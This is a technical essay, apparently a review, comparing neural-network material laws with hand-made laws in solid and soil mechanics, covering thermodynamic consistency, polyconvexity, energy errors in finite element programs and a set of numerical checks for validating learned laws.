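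The more flexible network was not always more accurate. In a second set of experiments, on another polymer, the researchers trained both designs on uniaxial tension alone and tested them on a bulge test, which inflates a membrane and stretches it equally in two directions. The error was 183% for the eight-term network and about 1,500% for the fully connected one. At a stretch of 2, I₂ is 4.25 in uniaxial tension but 16.5 in equal biaxial stretching, so the bulge test is far outside the training data.

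The same polymer shows that even a readable formula gives little protection. With a penalty that removed unneeded terms, the eight-term network learned the following law from a plate with five holes, using one profile of stretches and one force reading:

ψ = 0.142 (I₁ − 3) + 0.006 (exp[0.937 (I₁ − 3)] − 1) + 0.011 (I₂ − 3).

From tension and shear tests, it learned a law with the same three terms. The coefficients were 0.141, 0.012 and 0.010, and the exponent was 0.726. The researchers describe the two laws as essentially the same model, but in the bulge test the first had an error of 159% and the second 70%. At a biaxial stretch of 2, the exponential term contributes nearly twice as much stress in the first law as in the second.

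The researchers conclude that the variety of deformations in the training data matters more than the choice between the two designs. Both designs did much better when new specimens resembled the training specimen. In a third set of experiments, they trained on one soft plate with a stiffer inclusion and predicted 22 others with inclusions of different shapes. The force error was about 3% for the best plate and 15% for the worst.

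### Four networks that agree on the data

Too little variety in the data is only part of the problem, so a good set of tests would not fully solve it. In *Concurrent enforcement of polyconvexity and true-stress–true-strain monotonicity in incompressible isotropic hyperelasticity*, Wollner, Klein and colleagues (2026) trained on all 56 points from Treloar's classic 1944 measurements of vulcanised rubber, which cover uniaxial tension, equal biaxial tension and pure shear.

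The researchers also imposed a stricter condition than most earlier work. Besides being polyconvex, the law should make the true stress (force per current area) rise whenever the true strain (the logarithm of the stretch) rises. In compressible materials, polyconvexity does not guarantee this. The researchers knew of no compressible energy that met both conditions at every deformation until shortly before publication, when they received two examples. For incompressible materials, they proved that a common way of ensuring polyconvexity, which Ball introduced in 1976, also makes the true stress rise with the true strain.

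They built four polyconvex networks with 16 hidden units each, which differ mainly in their inputs. Three are also guaranteed to predict rising true stress. This has not been proven for the fourth, which uses stretches that can be negative. The researchers trained each network five times and kept the best fit. The table also gives the errors for a 3D-printed polymer, for which they had 14 data points from uniaxial tension.

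| Inputs | Mean squared error, Treloar's rubber (MPa²) | Mean squared error, printed polymer (MPa²) |
|---|---|---|
| I₁ and I₂ | 0.0038 | 1.9 |
| Square roots of I₁ and I₂ | 0.0016 | 1.8 |
| Stretches and their products | 0.0016 | 0.0078 |
| Signed stretches and their products | 0.0017 | 0.0025 |

All four networks fit Treloar's rubber data well enough for practical use, and their curves are hard to tell apart. Beyond the largest measured stretch, the true stress keeps rising in all four, but the curves differ widely in size and shape. Two conventional rubber laws also diverge from each other in this range.

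The mathematics of the first two networks explains why. In each, the contribution of I₁ to the true stress in uniaxial tension is a learned coefficient times a geometric factor that depends only on the stretch λ. The coefficient is a weighted sum of S-shaped functions, because the slope of softplus is S-shaped, so it becomes constant at large stretches. The geometric factors are

2(λ² − 1/λ) for I₁, and (λ² − 1/λ) / √(λ² + 2/λ) for its square root.

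At large stretches, the first grows with the square of λ and the second in proportion to λ. Once the coefficient is constant, stretching the rubber from 10 to 20 times its length multiplies this stress by about four in the first network and about two in the second. The designer's choice of inputs determines these factors, and the measurements do not affect them.

All the networks also produce stress curves that begin to flatten beyond a stretch of about 10, although an ideal rubber should keep stiffening. Wollner and colleagues consider adding a condition on the curvature but note that many different curves would still satisfy it. They conclude that when several networks satisfy the physical constraints equally well, those constraints alone cannot determine which one an engineer should prefer.

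Repeated training does not expose the problem either. The five copies of each network extrapolated in much the same way, so an engineer who retrained a single design would see little spread in the predictions and might mistake that consistency for accuracy.

### Real behaviour that constraints exclude

In both studies the constraints were too weak to single out the right answer, but for other materials they are so strong that they exclude it. Suppose the shear stress in a dense sand rises to 100 kPa and then falls to 60 kPa as the grains loosen, and the data contain equally many points at each level. A network that cannot predict a fall in stress, fitted by least squares, predicts 80 kPa at both levels. It underestimates the peak by 20% and overestimates the remaining strength by 33%. The overestimate is the dangerous error in a slope or an excavation that has already begun to move. Cracking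 concrete poses the same problem.

A material can also lose stability on average even when each of its components is stable. In a soft block with thin stiff layers, compression along the layers reduces their resistance to sideways movement, as an axial load does in a slender column. At some load this resistance reaches zero and the layers buckle. A law for the averaged material must reproduce this loss of stability, which a polyconvex law cannot do. Klein, Ortigosa and colleagues (2026), in *On limitations of polyconvexity*, name damage, plasticity and averaged microstructures as cases where a real material may lose ellipticity, the weaker stability condition that polyconvexity implies. They consider thermodynamic consistency essential and polyconvexity an optional mathematical condition that engineers should judge by its effect on the application.

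Polyconvexity can exclude stable materials too. Klein and colleagues give the example

ψ = I₁ − 1/(2I₂) − (20/9) J,

in MPa, where J is the ratio of new to old volume. Because this energy curves downwards as I₂ grows, it fails the usual test for polyconvexity. They prove that it is nevertheless elliptic wherever

3(I₁ − c) / I₂² ≤ 1,

where c is the square of the smallest stretch. In the undeformed state the left side is 3 × (3 − 1) / 9, or 0.67. Under equal pressure from all sides, the guarantee holds until the block has shrunk to about 82% of its original volume. A standard polyconvex network could not represent this energy exactly, even for an engineer who never compresses the material that far.

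Most networks are more restricted still, because designers enforce polyconvexity with conditions that are sufficient but not necessary. For the printed polymer, for example, the network based on I₁ and I₂ had a root mean square error of about 1.4 MPa, compared with 0.05 MPa for the one based on signed stretches, though both are polyconvex. Wollner and colleagues attribute the poor fit to the choice of inputs and rule out a shortage of parameters. For materials with a preferred direction, suitable inputs may not be known. According to Klein and colleagues, nobody has yet proposed a complete set of polyconvex invariants for six of the crystal symmetries relevant to elastic materials.

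Wollner and colleagues note that laws built on dissipation potentials also cannot represent every inelastic material, and sand is a likely example. In the simplest version, the potential depends only on the rate of plastic strain, and the yield limit determines the direction of plastic flow. A sand with a friction angle of 35° would then also have a dilation angle of 35°, but real sand expands much less when sheared. One way to avoid this is to let the potential also depend on the current stress.

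Designers can often relax a constraint without abandoning it. Klein and colleagues suggest trying another polyconvex design first, then a weaker convexity condition, and leaving out polyconvexity only if the data cover a wide range of loading. *Constrained neural softening functions for the Mullins effect in parameter-dependent materials* (2026) offers networks with different levels of constraint for rubber that softens after its first stretch. Three of them guarantee every condition considered, including thermodynamic consistency and ellipticity. A fourth guarantees all of these except ellipticity, and an unrestricted version guarantees neither ellipticity nor thermodynamic consistency.

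### Built-in constraints and penalties

Fuhg and colleagues list three ways to impose physics on a learned law. Designers can choose an architecture that always satisfies the constraint, penalise violations during training, or reject trained networks that violate it. Penalties are the easiest to add because they don't change the network's structure. *AI Meets Plasticity* (2026), a survey of learned plasticity laws, describes several penalties that use free energy and dissipation, including one that penalises any decrease in plastic work.

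The elastic sheet shows what a penalty does when the data conflict with the law. The two measured cross-stiffnesses were 32 and 28 GPa. If a and b are the fitted values, training with a penalty of weight p minimises

(a − 32)² + (b − 28)² + p(a − b)².

The best fit has a − b = 4/(1 + 2p), where p is the penalty weight. Without a penalty, the sheet releases 4 kJ per cubic metre on each square cycle. It releases 1.33 kJ with p = 1 and 0.19 kJ with p = 10. The energy released stays above zero for any finite weight, but it is zero if the network outputs a single energy.

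Built-in constraints may make training harder, though the best direct evidence comes from chemistry. *A systematic comparison of hard- and soft-constrained physics-informed molecular machine learning* (2026) tests networks that predict fluid properties, which must satisfy a thermodynamic relation called the Clapeyron equation. It cites an earlier comparison in which built-in and penalised versions were about equally accurate, but only the built-in version satisfied its thermodynamic relation exactly. In the new tests, the built-in version's predictions of the heat of vaporisation were more scattered. The researchers think this is because it calculates that quantity from four other predictions, whose errors carry over. A network that obtains stress by differentiating an energy might have a similar problem, but these results do not establish that for solids.

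Projection guarantees that a network's output satisfies the second law, without restricting the rest of the network. *Stable and Interpretable Multi-Mode Rheological Universal Differential Equations (mmRUDEs)* (2026) uses it for polymer liquids. If the output violates the law, a final layer makes the smallest correction needed to satisfy it. If a network predicted that the steel bar's plastic strain shrinks under elastic tension, the projection would replace the change with zero, the correct value in that case. If the correct change were positive, the projection would still return zero, which satisfies the second law but is wrong.

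A penalty has a clear advantage for optional conditions such as polyconvexity, because it lets the network depart from the condition where the material does. Klein and colleagues report that terms promoting convexity have improved unconstrained networks for magnetically responsive composites and soft rubber. *Towards Rapid Constitutive Model Discovery from Multi-Modal Data* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an indicator of polyconvexity that designers can add to the training error for this purpose. A penalty has no such advantage for energy conservation, because building that condition into the network excludes no correct material law.

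### How far lawfulness narrows the errors

Supporters of physics-based networks can reply that the constraints, though limited as these failures show, still reduce the number of tests needed. A linear law that connects six stresses to six strains has 36 constants. If the stresses derive from a free energy, 15 pairs of constants must be equal, which leaves 21. If the material is also isotropic, only two remain, for example Young's modulus and Poisson's ratio (how much a bar narrows as it lengthens). Stability requires a positive Young's modulus and a Poisson's ratio between −1 and 0.5, but steel and rubber both meet these conditions. One tension test that measures both lengthening and narrowing gives the two constants, whereas a law with 36 free constants would need many tests.

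For nonlinear rubber, the same reductions leave an unknown function of two invariants instead of two unknown numbers, and tests determine that function only over the deformations they cover. Networks that obey physical laws can therefore agree closely on Treloar's data and diverge beyond them. Tan and colleagues point out that when a data set is small, many material laws may explain its few tests equally well. They call a model trustworthy if it behaves reasonably and not erratically in unseen states. A network that obeys physical laws can meet that standard and still predict a stress far from the correct one.

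There is good evidence that the narrowing helps in practice. Wollner and colleagues cite earlier work in which constraints reduced the data needed for training, and repeated trainings of one design differed more without polyconvexity. Han and colleagues' convex network tolerated considerable noise, and its law approached the true one as they refined the displacement data. Klein and colleagues add that networks without polyconvexity can learn stable behaviour from data for some types of loading, but cannot guarantee it for others and often generalise less well.

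The errors that remain in a network that obeys physical laws are also easier to find and correct. If such a network has the wrong stiffness at a stretch of 3.5, a tension test to that stretch reveals the error and supplies the data to fix it. A network with a separate output for each stress component could pass the same test and still predict stresses that would create energy under combined tension and shear.

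## Whether hand-made material laws are safer

The alternative to a learned law is usually a hand-made one, so engineers should compare the faults of the two. Hand-made laws can also violate thermodynamics. Some common soil laws create energy over closed loading cycles, and commercial finite element programs add further energy errors.

### A soil law that creates energy

Soil becomes stiffer as pressure pushes its grains together. A simple law for this uses two measures of stress, the mean pressure p and the shear stress q, which in a triaxial test is the axial pressure minus the surrounding pressure. The volumetric strain εᵥ depends only on p, and the shear strain is

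εₛ = q / (3G),

where the shear modulus G grows with p. Both parts of the law can fit laboratory tests well, one in compression and the other in shear.

The work done on the soil in a small step is p dεᵥ + q dεₛ per unit volume. If the soil has a free energy ψ, then p = ∂ψ/∂εᵥ and q = ∂ψ/∂εₛ. The order of differentiation does not matter, so

∂p/∂εₛ = ∂q/∂εᵥ.

The left side is zero because p depends only on the volumetric strain. The right side is 3εₛ dG/dεᵥ, which is nonzero once the soil has sheared, because compressing the soil raises the pressure, which raises G. Therefore, no free energy can produce this law. The elastic sheet with unequal cross-stiffnesses fails the same condition.

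Suppose the soil's shear modulus G is 100 times the pressure p, so it is 10 MPa at 100 kPa and 20 MPa at 200 kPa. The soil returns all the work of compression when it expands, so only the shear work matters.

| Leg | Pressure (kPa) | Shear strain | Shear work put in (J/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shear | 100 | 0 to 0.001 | 15 |
| Compress | 100 to 200 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Release the shear | 200 | 0.001 to 0 | −30 |
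| Expand | 200 to 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole cycle | | | −15 |

The modelled soil releases 15 J per cubic metre on every cycle, whereas real soil would lose energy. According to *Elasticity*, an online teaching text on soil models, engineers can neglect plastic strain only for strain amplitudes up to about 0.00001 in sand and 0.0001 in clay. But a law that is purely elastic inside its yield surface (the set of stresses at which yielding begins) has no energy loss there to offset the energy it wrongly releases.

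According to Szalwinski's *Multi-Scale Theory of Elasticity for Geomaterials* (2019), Zytynski and colleagues showed in 1978 that common empirical soil laws do not conserve energy. In these laws, the bulk modulus, which measures resistance to a change of volume, is a linear function of pressure. Szalwinski still counts these laws among the more commonly accepted ones, although researchers have known about the problem for four decades.

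Many soil models apply the shear law in increments, dq = 3G dεₛ, which makes the stress drift as well. If the soil goes through the cycle in the opposite direction, starting with compression, it returns to its original shape with a shear stress of 30 kPa and has again released 15 J. The next cycle adds another 30 kPa. *Elasticity* strongly discourages incremental laws of this type for cyclic loading, such as waves passing through the ground.

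The simplest repair is to keep G constant, which makes both sides of the condition zero. However, *Cam–clay Models in Mechanics of Granular Materials* warns that this can give a negative Poisson's ratio. If the bulk modulus is 200 times p and G stays at 10 MPa, Poisson's ratio is 0.29 when p is 100 kPa but −0.18 when p is 20 kPa, so the model would predict that soil near the surface becomes thicker when stretched.

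A better repair starts from an energy function. In *Pressure-Dependent Elasticity and Energy Conservation in Elastoplastic Models for Soils*, Einav and Puzrin present one that covers a wide range of measured relations between stiffness and pressure. If the shear stress q depends on the volumetric strain, the pressure p must also depend on the shear strain, so shearing the soil at constant volume changes its pressure. They report that this coupling, which conventional laws leave out, significantly affects predictions for soil that cannot drain.

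Szalwinski notes that energy-conserving solutions exist if the bulk and shear moduli grow with the same power of pressure. Tests suggest that the powers differ, and he knew of no energy-conserving solution for that case. His own theory adds the packing of the grains as an internal variable.

### Energy errors in rubber laws and commercial programs

A published law for rubber has a similar fault. Filled rubber softens after its first stretch (the Mullins effect). A popular family of laws describes this by multiplying the stress of an ordinary elastic law by a softening factor η, which is below 1 whenever the rubber is less deformed than at its past maximum. If ψ₀ is the stored energy of the elastic law, the work in a small step is η dψ₀. Around a closed cycle below the past maximum, the total work is zero if η depends only on ψ₀.

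In a 2002 law by Elías-Zúñiga and Beatty, η depends on a different measure of deformation, so the rubber can take in energy where η is low and return it where η is high. In *On the thermodynamics of pseudo-elastic material models to reproduce the Mullins effect*, Naumann and Ihlemann (2014) simulated repeated cycles of combined stretching and shearing with this law and found that the stored energy fell on every cycle, without limit.

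They also examined an earlier law by Ogden and Roxburgh, in which η does depend on ψ₀. This law creates no energy, but its free energy implies that the rubber stores all the work of softening and turns none into heat, whereas every microscopic theory of the effect predicts some heat. Naumann and Ihlemann proposed a free energy that corrects this and keeps the dissipation non-negative under weak conditions on η.

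Energy errors can also come from the finite element program. When deformations are large, a program that updates stress in increments must use a formula called an objective stress rate to separate the effect of deformation from that of rotation. Most commercial programs use the Jaumann rate of Cauchy stress, which omits a term equal to the stress times the rate of volume change, so the computed stress and strain do not give the correct work. The size of the error depends roughly on the ratio of stress to stiffness, which is 0.1% for elastic steel at 200 MPa but 10% for a foam with a stiffness of 10 MPa under a stress of 1 MPa.

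In *Work conjugacy error in commercial finite-element codes*, Bažant, Gattu and Vorel (2012) simulated an object pressing into a naval sandwich plate with a foam core. The error reached 28.8% in the load and 15.3% in the work. They expect similar errors for other highly compressible materials, including silt, organic soils and light wood.

Abaqus uses another formula, the Green–Naghdi rate, in its explicit routine VUMAT. Bažant and Vorel tested it in 2013 on a notched steel cylinder that formed a band of intense shear under compression. The energy error exceeded 5% when the cylinder had shortened by 26%, and 30% when it had shortened by 38%. Bažant writes in his overview *Objective Stress Rates in Finite Strain of Inelastic Solid* that the error is negligible in many applications but can reach 30% to 100% in some practical ones.

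A learned law that supplies stress increments to these programs can lead to the same errors. A network that computes the stress directly from the total deformation avoids them, because it needs no stress rate. For incremental laws, Bažant and colleagues give a correction to the tangent stiffness that engineers can add to the user subroutine.

### Sand and Drucker's postulate

Another rule, associated flow, is wrong for sand. Under this rule, which comes from the classical theory of metals, plastic strain is perpendicular to the yield surface. Tsegaye (2021), in *Cyclic stress-dilatancy relations and associated flow for soils*, explains that this works poorly for soils whose yield surface follows Coulomb's theory of friction. Engineers therefore use non-associated flow, in which the yield surface limits the stress and a separate function, the plastic potential, sets the direction of the plastic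 strain.

Consider sand sliding under a normal pressure σ with a friction angle φ, so that the shear stress is σ tan φ. As it slides, its grains ride over each other and it expands at a dilation angle δ. The shear stress does work on the sand, while the expansion pushes back against the pressure. For each unit of plastic shear strain, the sand dissipates

σ (tan φ − tan δ).

Associated flow makes the dilation angle equal to the friction angle, so the dissipation is zero and the grains would rub against each other without producing heat. With a friction angle of 35° and a more realistic dilation angle of 5°, sand under 100 kPa dissipates 61 kJ per cubic metre for each unit of shear strain. In this simple law, the second law of thermodynamics only requires that the dilation angle not exceed the friction angle.

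Drucker's postulate is stricter and implies that the change in stress times the accompanying plastic strain is never negative. Suppose the normal pressure on the sliding sand falls from 100 to 90 kPa and the shear stress from 70 to 63 kPa, while the sand shears by a further 0.001 and expands by 0.00009. The shear part of the product is −7 J per cubic metre and the expansion part is +0.9 J, so the total is about −6 J and the postulate fails. Yet the sand dissipates about 58 J per cubic metre in this step, which is consistent with the second law. The postulate is a condition for stability, and a material that keeps sliding while its load falls may be unstable.

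Some non-associated laws need no dilation angle. *Analytical and numerical relaxation results for models in soil mechanics* (2022) uses a flow rule for pressure-dependent soils in which plastic strain changes the shape of the soil but not its volume. The rule compares the actual stress only with permissible stresses at the same pressure.

Non-associated flow makes the tangent stiffness matrix nonsymmetric. The ABAQUS worked example *Indentation of a crushable foam plate* uses the program's option for nonsymmetric matrices because the iterations would otherwise converge too slowly. The learned tangent LLᵀ of Xu and colleagues is always symmetric, so it cannot represent non-associated flow. An engineer who insisted on a symmetric, stable tangent for sand would reject the non-associated law, even though it is more realistic.

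### What a reviewer can check

Hand-made laws are therefore not generally more thermodynamically consistent than neural networks, but people can more easily find their faults and say when they matter. The argument against the soil law took a few lines of algebra and covers every pressure and strain. To find the same fault in a black-box network, a reviewer would have to choose loading cycles and test the network on them numerically.

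The small number of parameters also helps. The usual Mohr-Coulomb law has five: Young's modulus, Poisson's ratio, cohesion, friction angle and dilation angle. Engineers can also use strength parameters such as the friction angle, which a black-box network lacks, in other calculations. Potgieter and Jacobsz (2019), in *Comparing the factors of safety from finite element and limit equilibrium analyses*, studied excavations held up by steel bars or anchors in the ground, comparing finite element analyses that used Mohr-Coulomb with traditional calculations. The simplest of these calculations treats the soil behind the wall as a sliding wedge and fits in a spreadsheet. Under certain conditions the factors of safety were comparable, provided that both methods considered the same failure mechanism.

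Engineers have also learned from long use where particular laws fail. For example, the incremental soil law drifts under repeated loading, and Mohr-Coulomb can overestimate the strength of soft clay that cannot drain. Engineers have no such experience with a new network, and retraining a network can change its behaviour enough to make earlier experience with it unreliable.

### Poor fit and misuse

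A law with few parameters can describe only simple behaviour. *Elasticity* notes that engineers can, strictly speaking, calibrate the linear elastic law for soil at only one stress and one density. Adding parameters improves the fit but requires more tests. The High-Cycle Accumulation model, a hand-made law for soils loaded up to millions of times, has seven empirical constants. *Towards physics-consistent machine learning models* (Polo-Mendoza, Tafili and colleagues, 2026) says that finding them typically takes extensive laboratory work.

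They hope eventually to replace the calibration with a network that needs only common descriptions of a soil, such as its grain sizes. As a first step, they trained a separate network for each of two sands on 100,000 samples generated by the hand-made law. The layer sizes imply that each network has about 2.8 million weights, compared with the law's seven constants. This approach does not yet save any tests, because someone must first calibrate the law that generates the data.

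Polo-Mendoza and colleagues report that the networks matched laboratory measurements slightly better than the law did. This is hard to explain, since the training data contained only the law's predictions, and it may be due to chance. They attribute the better match to a penalty on negative strain accumulation, which they link to the second law of thermodynamics. But the network's last layer only gives values between 0 and 1, so its raw output is never negative and would never trigger such a penalty.

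Familiar laws are also easy to misuse. Potgieter and Jacobsz call Mohr-Coulomb the most widely used soil model in practice and warn that engineers may run finite element software without fully understanding their choices. One of their recommendations concerns the stress in the ground before digging, which programs often calculate by switching on gravity in an elastic soil. This gives a ratio of horizontal to vertical stress of ν/(1 − ν), where ν is Poisson's ratio, so the ratio is 0.25 for ν = 0.2. Sand with a friction angle of 30° and no cohesion fails if the ratio is below 0.33. A model with these inputs therefore starts with ground that has already failed, although the Poisson's ratio and the friction angle each look reasonable separately.

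Readable equations did not prevent the misuse of the Mohr-Coulomb model at Nicoll Highway. They are a safeguard only when a competent person checks them against site conditions and acts on the result.

### Networks inside a classical law

Some researchers keep the classical equations and use a network only for the part that is hard to write down. In Meng, He and colleagues' *A Deep-Learning-Based Constitutive Method for Geomaterials Using a Neural Cutting Plane Algorithm* (2026), that part is the yield surface. One small network gives the yield function, which is positive outside the surface, and another gives its gradient. As in the steel bar example, the program calculates an elastic trial stress and corrects it if it lies outside the yield surface. Here it estimates each correction from the learned gradient and repeats until the yield function is close to zero.

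If the network predicted a yield stress of 202 MPa for the bar instead of 200 MPa, the corrected stress would also be 202 MPa. An engineer can understand and measure such an error because it affects a single physical property. The elastic response still comes from the hand-made equations, so the network cannot give different stiffnesses for loading and unloading in the elastic range.

A weakness of the design is that nothing forces the two networks to agree. If the learned gradient also sets the direction of the plastic strain, an error in it would change how much the soil expands, even if the yield surface were exact. The evidence is also limited, because Meng and colleagues reproduced the Mohr-Coulomb law on steadily loaded triaxial compression paths, where the known formula would have worked just as well. This verifies the method but does not yet show that it can describe a soil for which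 no good formula exists.

Another approach puts complete hand-made laws inside the network. *Physically recurrent neural network for rate and path-dependent heterogeneous materials* (Maia, Rocha and colleagues, 2024) models a composite of elastic fibres in a polymer whose response depends on loading speed. The first part of the network, the encoder, converts the overall deformation into the deformations of a few imaginary material points. At each point, a hand-made law for the fibres or the polymer calculates the stress and updates the point's internal variables. The last part, the decoder, combines these stresses into the overall stress.

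The network's memory therefore consists of quantities with a known physical meaning, and its trained weights only distribute the deformation and combine the stresses. An earlier version reproduced unloading even though its training data included none. Maia and colleagues tested the new version on loading speeds absent from its training data, cyclic loading and relaxation, in which the stress falls while the deformation stays constant. It ran about a thousand times faster than the detailed simulation it replaced.

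A network can be thermodynamically inconsistent even if the material laws inside it are consistent. For example, a network for the elastic sheet might contain one imaginary point with the correct law, an encoder that multiplies the strain in direction 2 by 1.05, and a decoder that multiplies the stress in that direction by 0.95. The cross-stiffnesses would then be 31.5 and 28.5 GPa, and the sheet would release 3 kJ per cubic metre on the square cycle. If the encoder and decoder used the same factor, the cross-stiffnesses would be equal and the sheet would release no net energy on the cycle.

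### Equations discovered from data

A computer can also search for the equations. Fuhg and colleagues describe two main methods. Symbolic regression builds formulas from operators, constants and standard functions, and improves them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates. The search is slow, may not find a good formula and can struggle with very complex behaviour. Sparse regression starts from a catalogue of candidate terms and keeps only the few needed. It is fast and often guaranteed to converge, but someone has to choose the catalogue. If the catalogue lacks the right term, the resulting formula may be short and readable but describe the wrong behaviour.

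Fuhg and colleagues expect simple formulas to overfit less and extrapolate better, as long as the same physics applies outside the data. The eight-term rubber network had a readable formula and still made errors, but they could be traced to specific terms, which would be much harder in a network with thousands of weights. Discovered equations can also be checked with the same algebra as hand-made ones. If regression on compression and shear tests returned the soil law with G growing with p, the fit might be excellent, but a reviewer could still prove in a few lines that the law creates energy.

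## Which checks catch which errors

A black-box network has no equations to check by algebra, so a reviewer has to run numerical tests. Each test detects only some kinds of error. Tests at a single material point take seconds and need no new measurements, so it makes sense to start there and end with a physical experiment. This order also makes errors easier to trace, because little besides the law itself can go wrong at a material point.

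| Check | What it measures | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed strain cycles | Net work over a cycle | Energy creation | Wrong stiffness or strength |
| Sign of dissipation | Energy lost in each increment | Negative dissipation | A wrong split between stored energy and heat |
| Rotated inputs | Change of stress when the observer or the specimen turns | Loss of objectivity or material symmetry | Errors that are equal in all directions |
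| Zero increments | Change of stress at constant strain | Drift | Errors while the strain changes |
| Step refinement | Effect of dividing a path more finely | Dependence on the number of steps | Convergence to a wrong stress |
| Tangent against finite differences | Gap between the returned tangent and the actual slope | Coding errors in the tangent | A bad law with a correctly coded tangent |
| Stability of the tangent | Lowest stiffness in any direction | False softening | Energy creation in a stable law |
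| Subroutine agreement | Gap between the training code and the solver's routine | Translation errors | Faults that both versions share |
| Single element | Response inside the solver | Errors in iteration and stored memory | Concentration of strain, transfer of load |
| New structure with a known law | Stress errors across a structure | Errors at strains that real shapes produce | Errors in the known law |
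| Physical test outside the training data | Gap between prediction and measurement | A law that does not suit the material | States that the specimen never reaches |

### Tests at a material point

A closed cycle tests energy conservation only if the strain path encloses an area, so the strain components must change at different times, as on the square path. The engineer should run the cycle in both directions. For a nonlinear law, the computed work also contains an integration error. Halving the strain steps cuts this error to about a quarter, while any energy the law itself creates stays the same.

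If stress depends only on the current strain, it is quicker to check that the 15 pairs of corresponding off-diagonal entries in the tangent stiffness matrix are equal throughout the strain range of interest.

In a material that yields, large cycles can hide a fault. When the strain of the steel bar alternates between −0.002 and 0.002, the bar should dissipate 800 kJ per cubic metre in each cycle. The network with slightly different slopes for loading and unloading released only 20 J on its small cycle, too little to notice in 800 kJ. Small cycles inside the elastic range, started from many different stresses, are therefore a more sensitive test. For a network with memory, the net work equals the dissipation only when the stress and the memory both return to their starting values, so the engineer should repeat each cycle until they do. If the network has its own free energy, the engineer can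 calculate the dissipation directly at every increment.

Rotation tests need arbitrary angles, because quarter turns alone can miss errors. Suppose a learned law for an isotropic sheet has the correct direct stiffness of 100 GPa and cross-stiffness of 30 GPa, but a shear stiffness of 50 GPa instead of 35 GPa. The law passes a quarter-turn test because the rotation leaves these stiffnesses unchanged. At 45°, however, a stretch of 0.001 gives a stress of 115 MPa along the stretch, compared with 100 MPa along the axes.

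To test zero increments, the engineer calls the law thousands of times at the same strain and looks for drift in the stress. The test should include stressed states, because a network that is steady at zero stress may drift at 150 MPa. If the material's response depends on time, some stress relaxation is correct. Step refinement should cover step sizes from the largest an implicit solver might take to the smallest an explicit solver will take. Each time the number of steps doubles, the difference between successive results should shrink.

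The tangent check compares the routine's tangent stiffness with the slope between two nearby strains,

(σ(ε + h) − σ(ε − h)) / 2h,

for each strain component in turn. The result depends on h. For the rippled steel bar, whose stress error repeats every 0.00003 of strain, h = 0.000015 spans exactly one ripple and gives 200 GPa everywhere. With h = 0.000001, the formula recovers the actual slopes, between about −9 and 409 GPa. If h is much smaller still, rounding errors take over. The formula also fails exactly at the yield point, where the slope is 200 GPa on one side and zero on the other. It gives 100 GPa there, which matches neither, so the engineer has to calculate the slope in the loading direction only.

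This check only compares the law with its own slope, so the rippled bar passes if its tangent is coded correctly. A separate stability test computes the lowest value of Δε · HΔε over all unit strain increments Δε, where H is the tangent matrix. The lowest value is −9 GPa for the rippled bar and 70 GPa for the energy-producing sheet, which is therefore stable. A negative value indicates an error if the material is a metal that hardens, but it may be correct for cracking concrete.

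### Explaining what a network has learned

Explainable AI methods estimate how strongly each input influences a network's output. Jakeman and colleagues recommend using these methods, and Pati and Mallikarjunaiah (2025) base a validation framework for material laws on them in *Neural Networks as Physics-Consistent Surrogates*. They trained three networks on synthetic data from hand-made laws for rubber, cyclically loaded metal and a viscoelastic material, then examined whether the networks had learned the physics behind the data.

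For the rubber network, the researchers multiplied the slope of the predicted stress by the stretch and compared the result with the stiffness in the reference law. The correlation was 0.97, and a similar comparison for the metal gave 0.93. Another method attributed 68% of the influence on the metal's stress to the plastic strain and 32% to the total strain. The researchers also fitted known formulas to the rubber network's predictions to express its behaviour in ordinary material constants. They conclude that the networks learned physical mechanisms and did not merely fit curves.

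The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Correlation does not depend on scale, so a network with half the true stiffness at every stretch would still score 1. In the reference law for the metal, stress is Young's modulus times the difference between the total and the plastic strain. Equal changes in the two strains should therefore have equal and opposite effects on the stress, but a share of 68% does not show that the network reproduces this relation. All the data were also noise-free and covered loading in only one direction, where any elastic stress curve conserves energy.

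Pati and Mallikarjunaiah also report some figures that contradict each other. They give the rubber network's mean squared error as 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ but put every individual error within 10⁻⁶, which would make the mean squared error at most 10⁻¹². Their methods could help an engineer notice that a network ignores an important input, but comparing slopes directly in GPa is a simpler and more informative way to check the stiffness itself.

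### Inside the solver

To compare the training code with the solver's subroutine, the engineer gives both the same sequence of strains and compares the stress, tangent and memory after every step. All six strain components should be nonzero and different. Otherwise the test can miss a change in their order or in the definition of shear strain. Abaqus, for example, passes the full change of angle to UMAT but half of it to VUMAT. If the network receives the wrong one, its shear strains are off by a factor of two. A simple tension test would miss this error because it involves no shear. The sequence should also include a trial strain that the solver later rejects, to check that the memory returns to its last accepted value.

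A simulation of a single element then tests the law together with the solver. At least one run should prescribe a force, because if the engineer prescribes the displacement of every node, there is no equilibrium to solve for and a wrong tangent has no effect. A single element cannot show how strain concentrates in part of a structure. For example, the steel law with the false dip gives a smooth curve in one element under prescribed displacement, and strain concentrates only when several elements share the load.

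### A new structure with a known answer

In the next check, the engineer simulates a structure not used in training, once with the learned law and once with the law that generated the training data. Any difference between the results comes from the learning. *CANN-EUCLID* compared its learned laws with the true ones in this way, and also along standard loading paths and over evenly sampled deformations. On the standard paths, the coefficient of determination was above 0.95 in most cases. But each path is a single line through a space of six independent strain components, so even a perfect score leaves most of that space untested.

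The other two checks were less favourable for the four laws that have a preferred direction and that the networks could not represent exactly. The errors below are multiples of a typical stress in the training data.

| True law | Median error, sampled deformations outside the training range | Median error, new plate | Largest error, new plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaney | 0.11 | 0.011 | 2.6 |
| Merodio–Ogden | 0.043 | 0.028 | 20 |
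| Humphrey–Yin | 0.41 | 0.036 | 17 |
| Gasser–Ogden–Holzapfel | 2.2 | 0.037 | 24 |

Neither median predicts the largest error well. The learned version of the Merodio–Ogden law had the lowest median error over the sampled deformations, but its largest error in the plate was nearly eight times that of the Meaney law. The Meaney law's largest error was confined to a small area, while the other three laws had large errors that were more spread out. An engineer who needs the stress at the edge of a hole should therefore look at a map of the errors as well as the median.

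The researchers divided every error by the same typical stress, so the largest values can be misleading. Where the true stress is many times higher than the typical one, an error of 24 may be a much smaller fraction of the local stress. The study also used an elastic material and noise-free simulated measurements, so it provides little evidence about errors that build up over a loading history.

Test error can also be a poor guide to how different laws perform in a structure. *Microstructure-Conditioned Surrogate Models for Graded Multiscale Optimization of Mycelium Composites* (2026) compares several learned laws for composites that contain mycelium, the thread-like part of a fungus. The ranking by test error did not fully match the laws' performance in a complete multiscale simulation. Plots of the stress at a few integration points showed that the ordinary network predicted stress in the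 undeformed material. A test at zero strain would have revealed this before the simulation.

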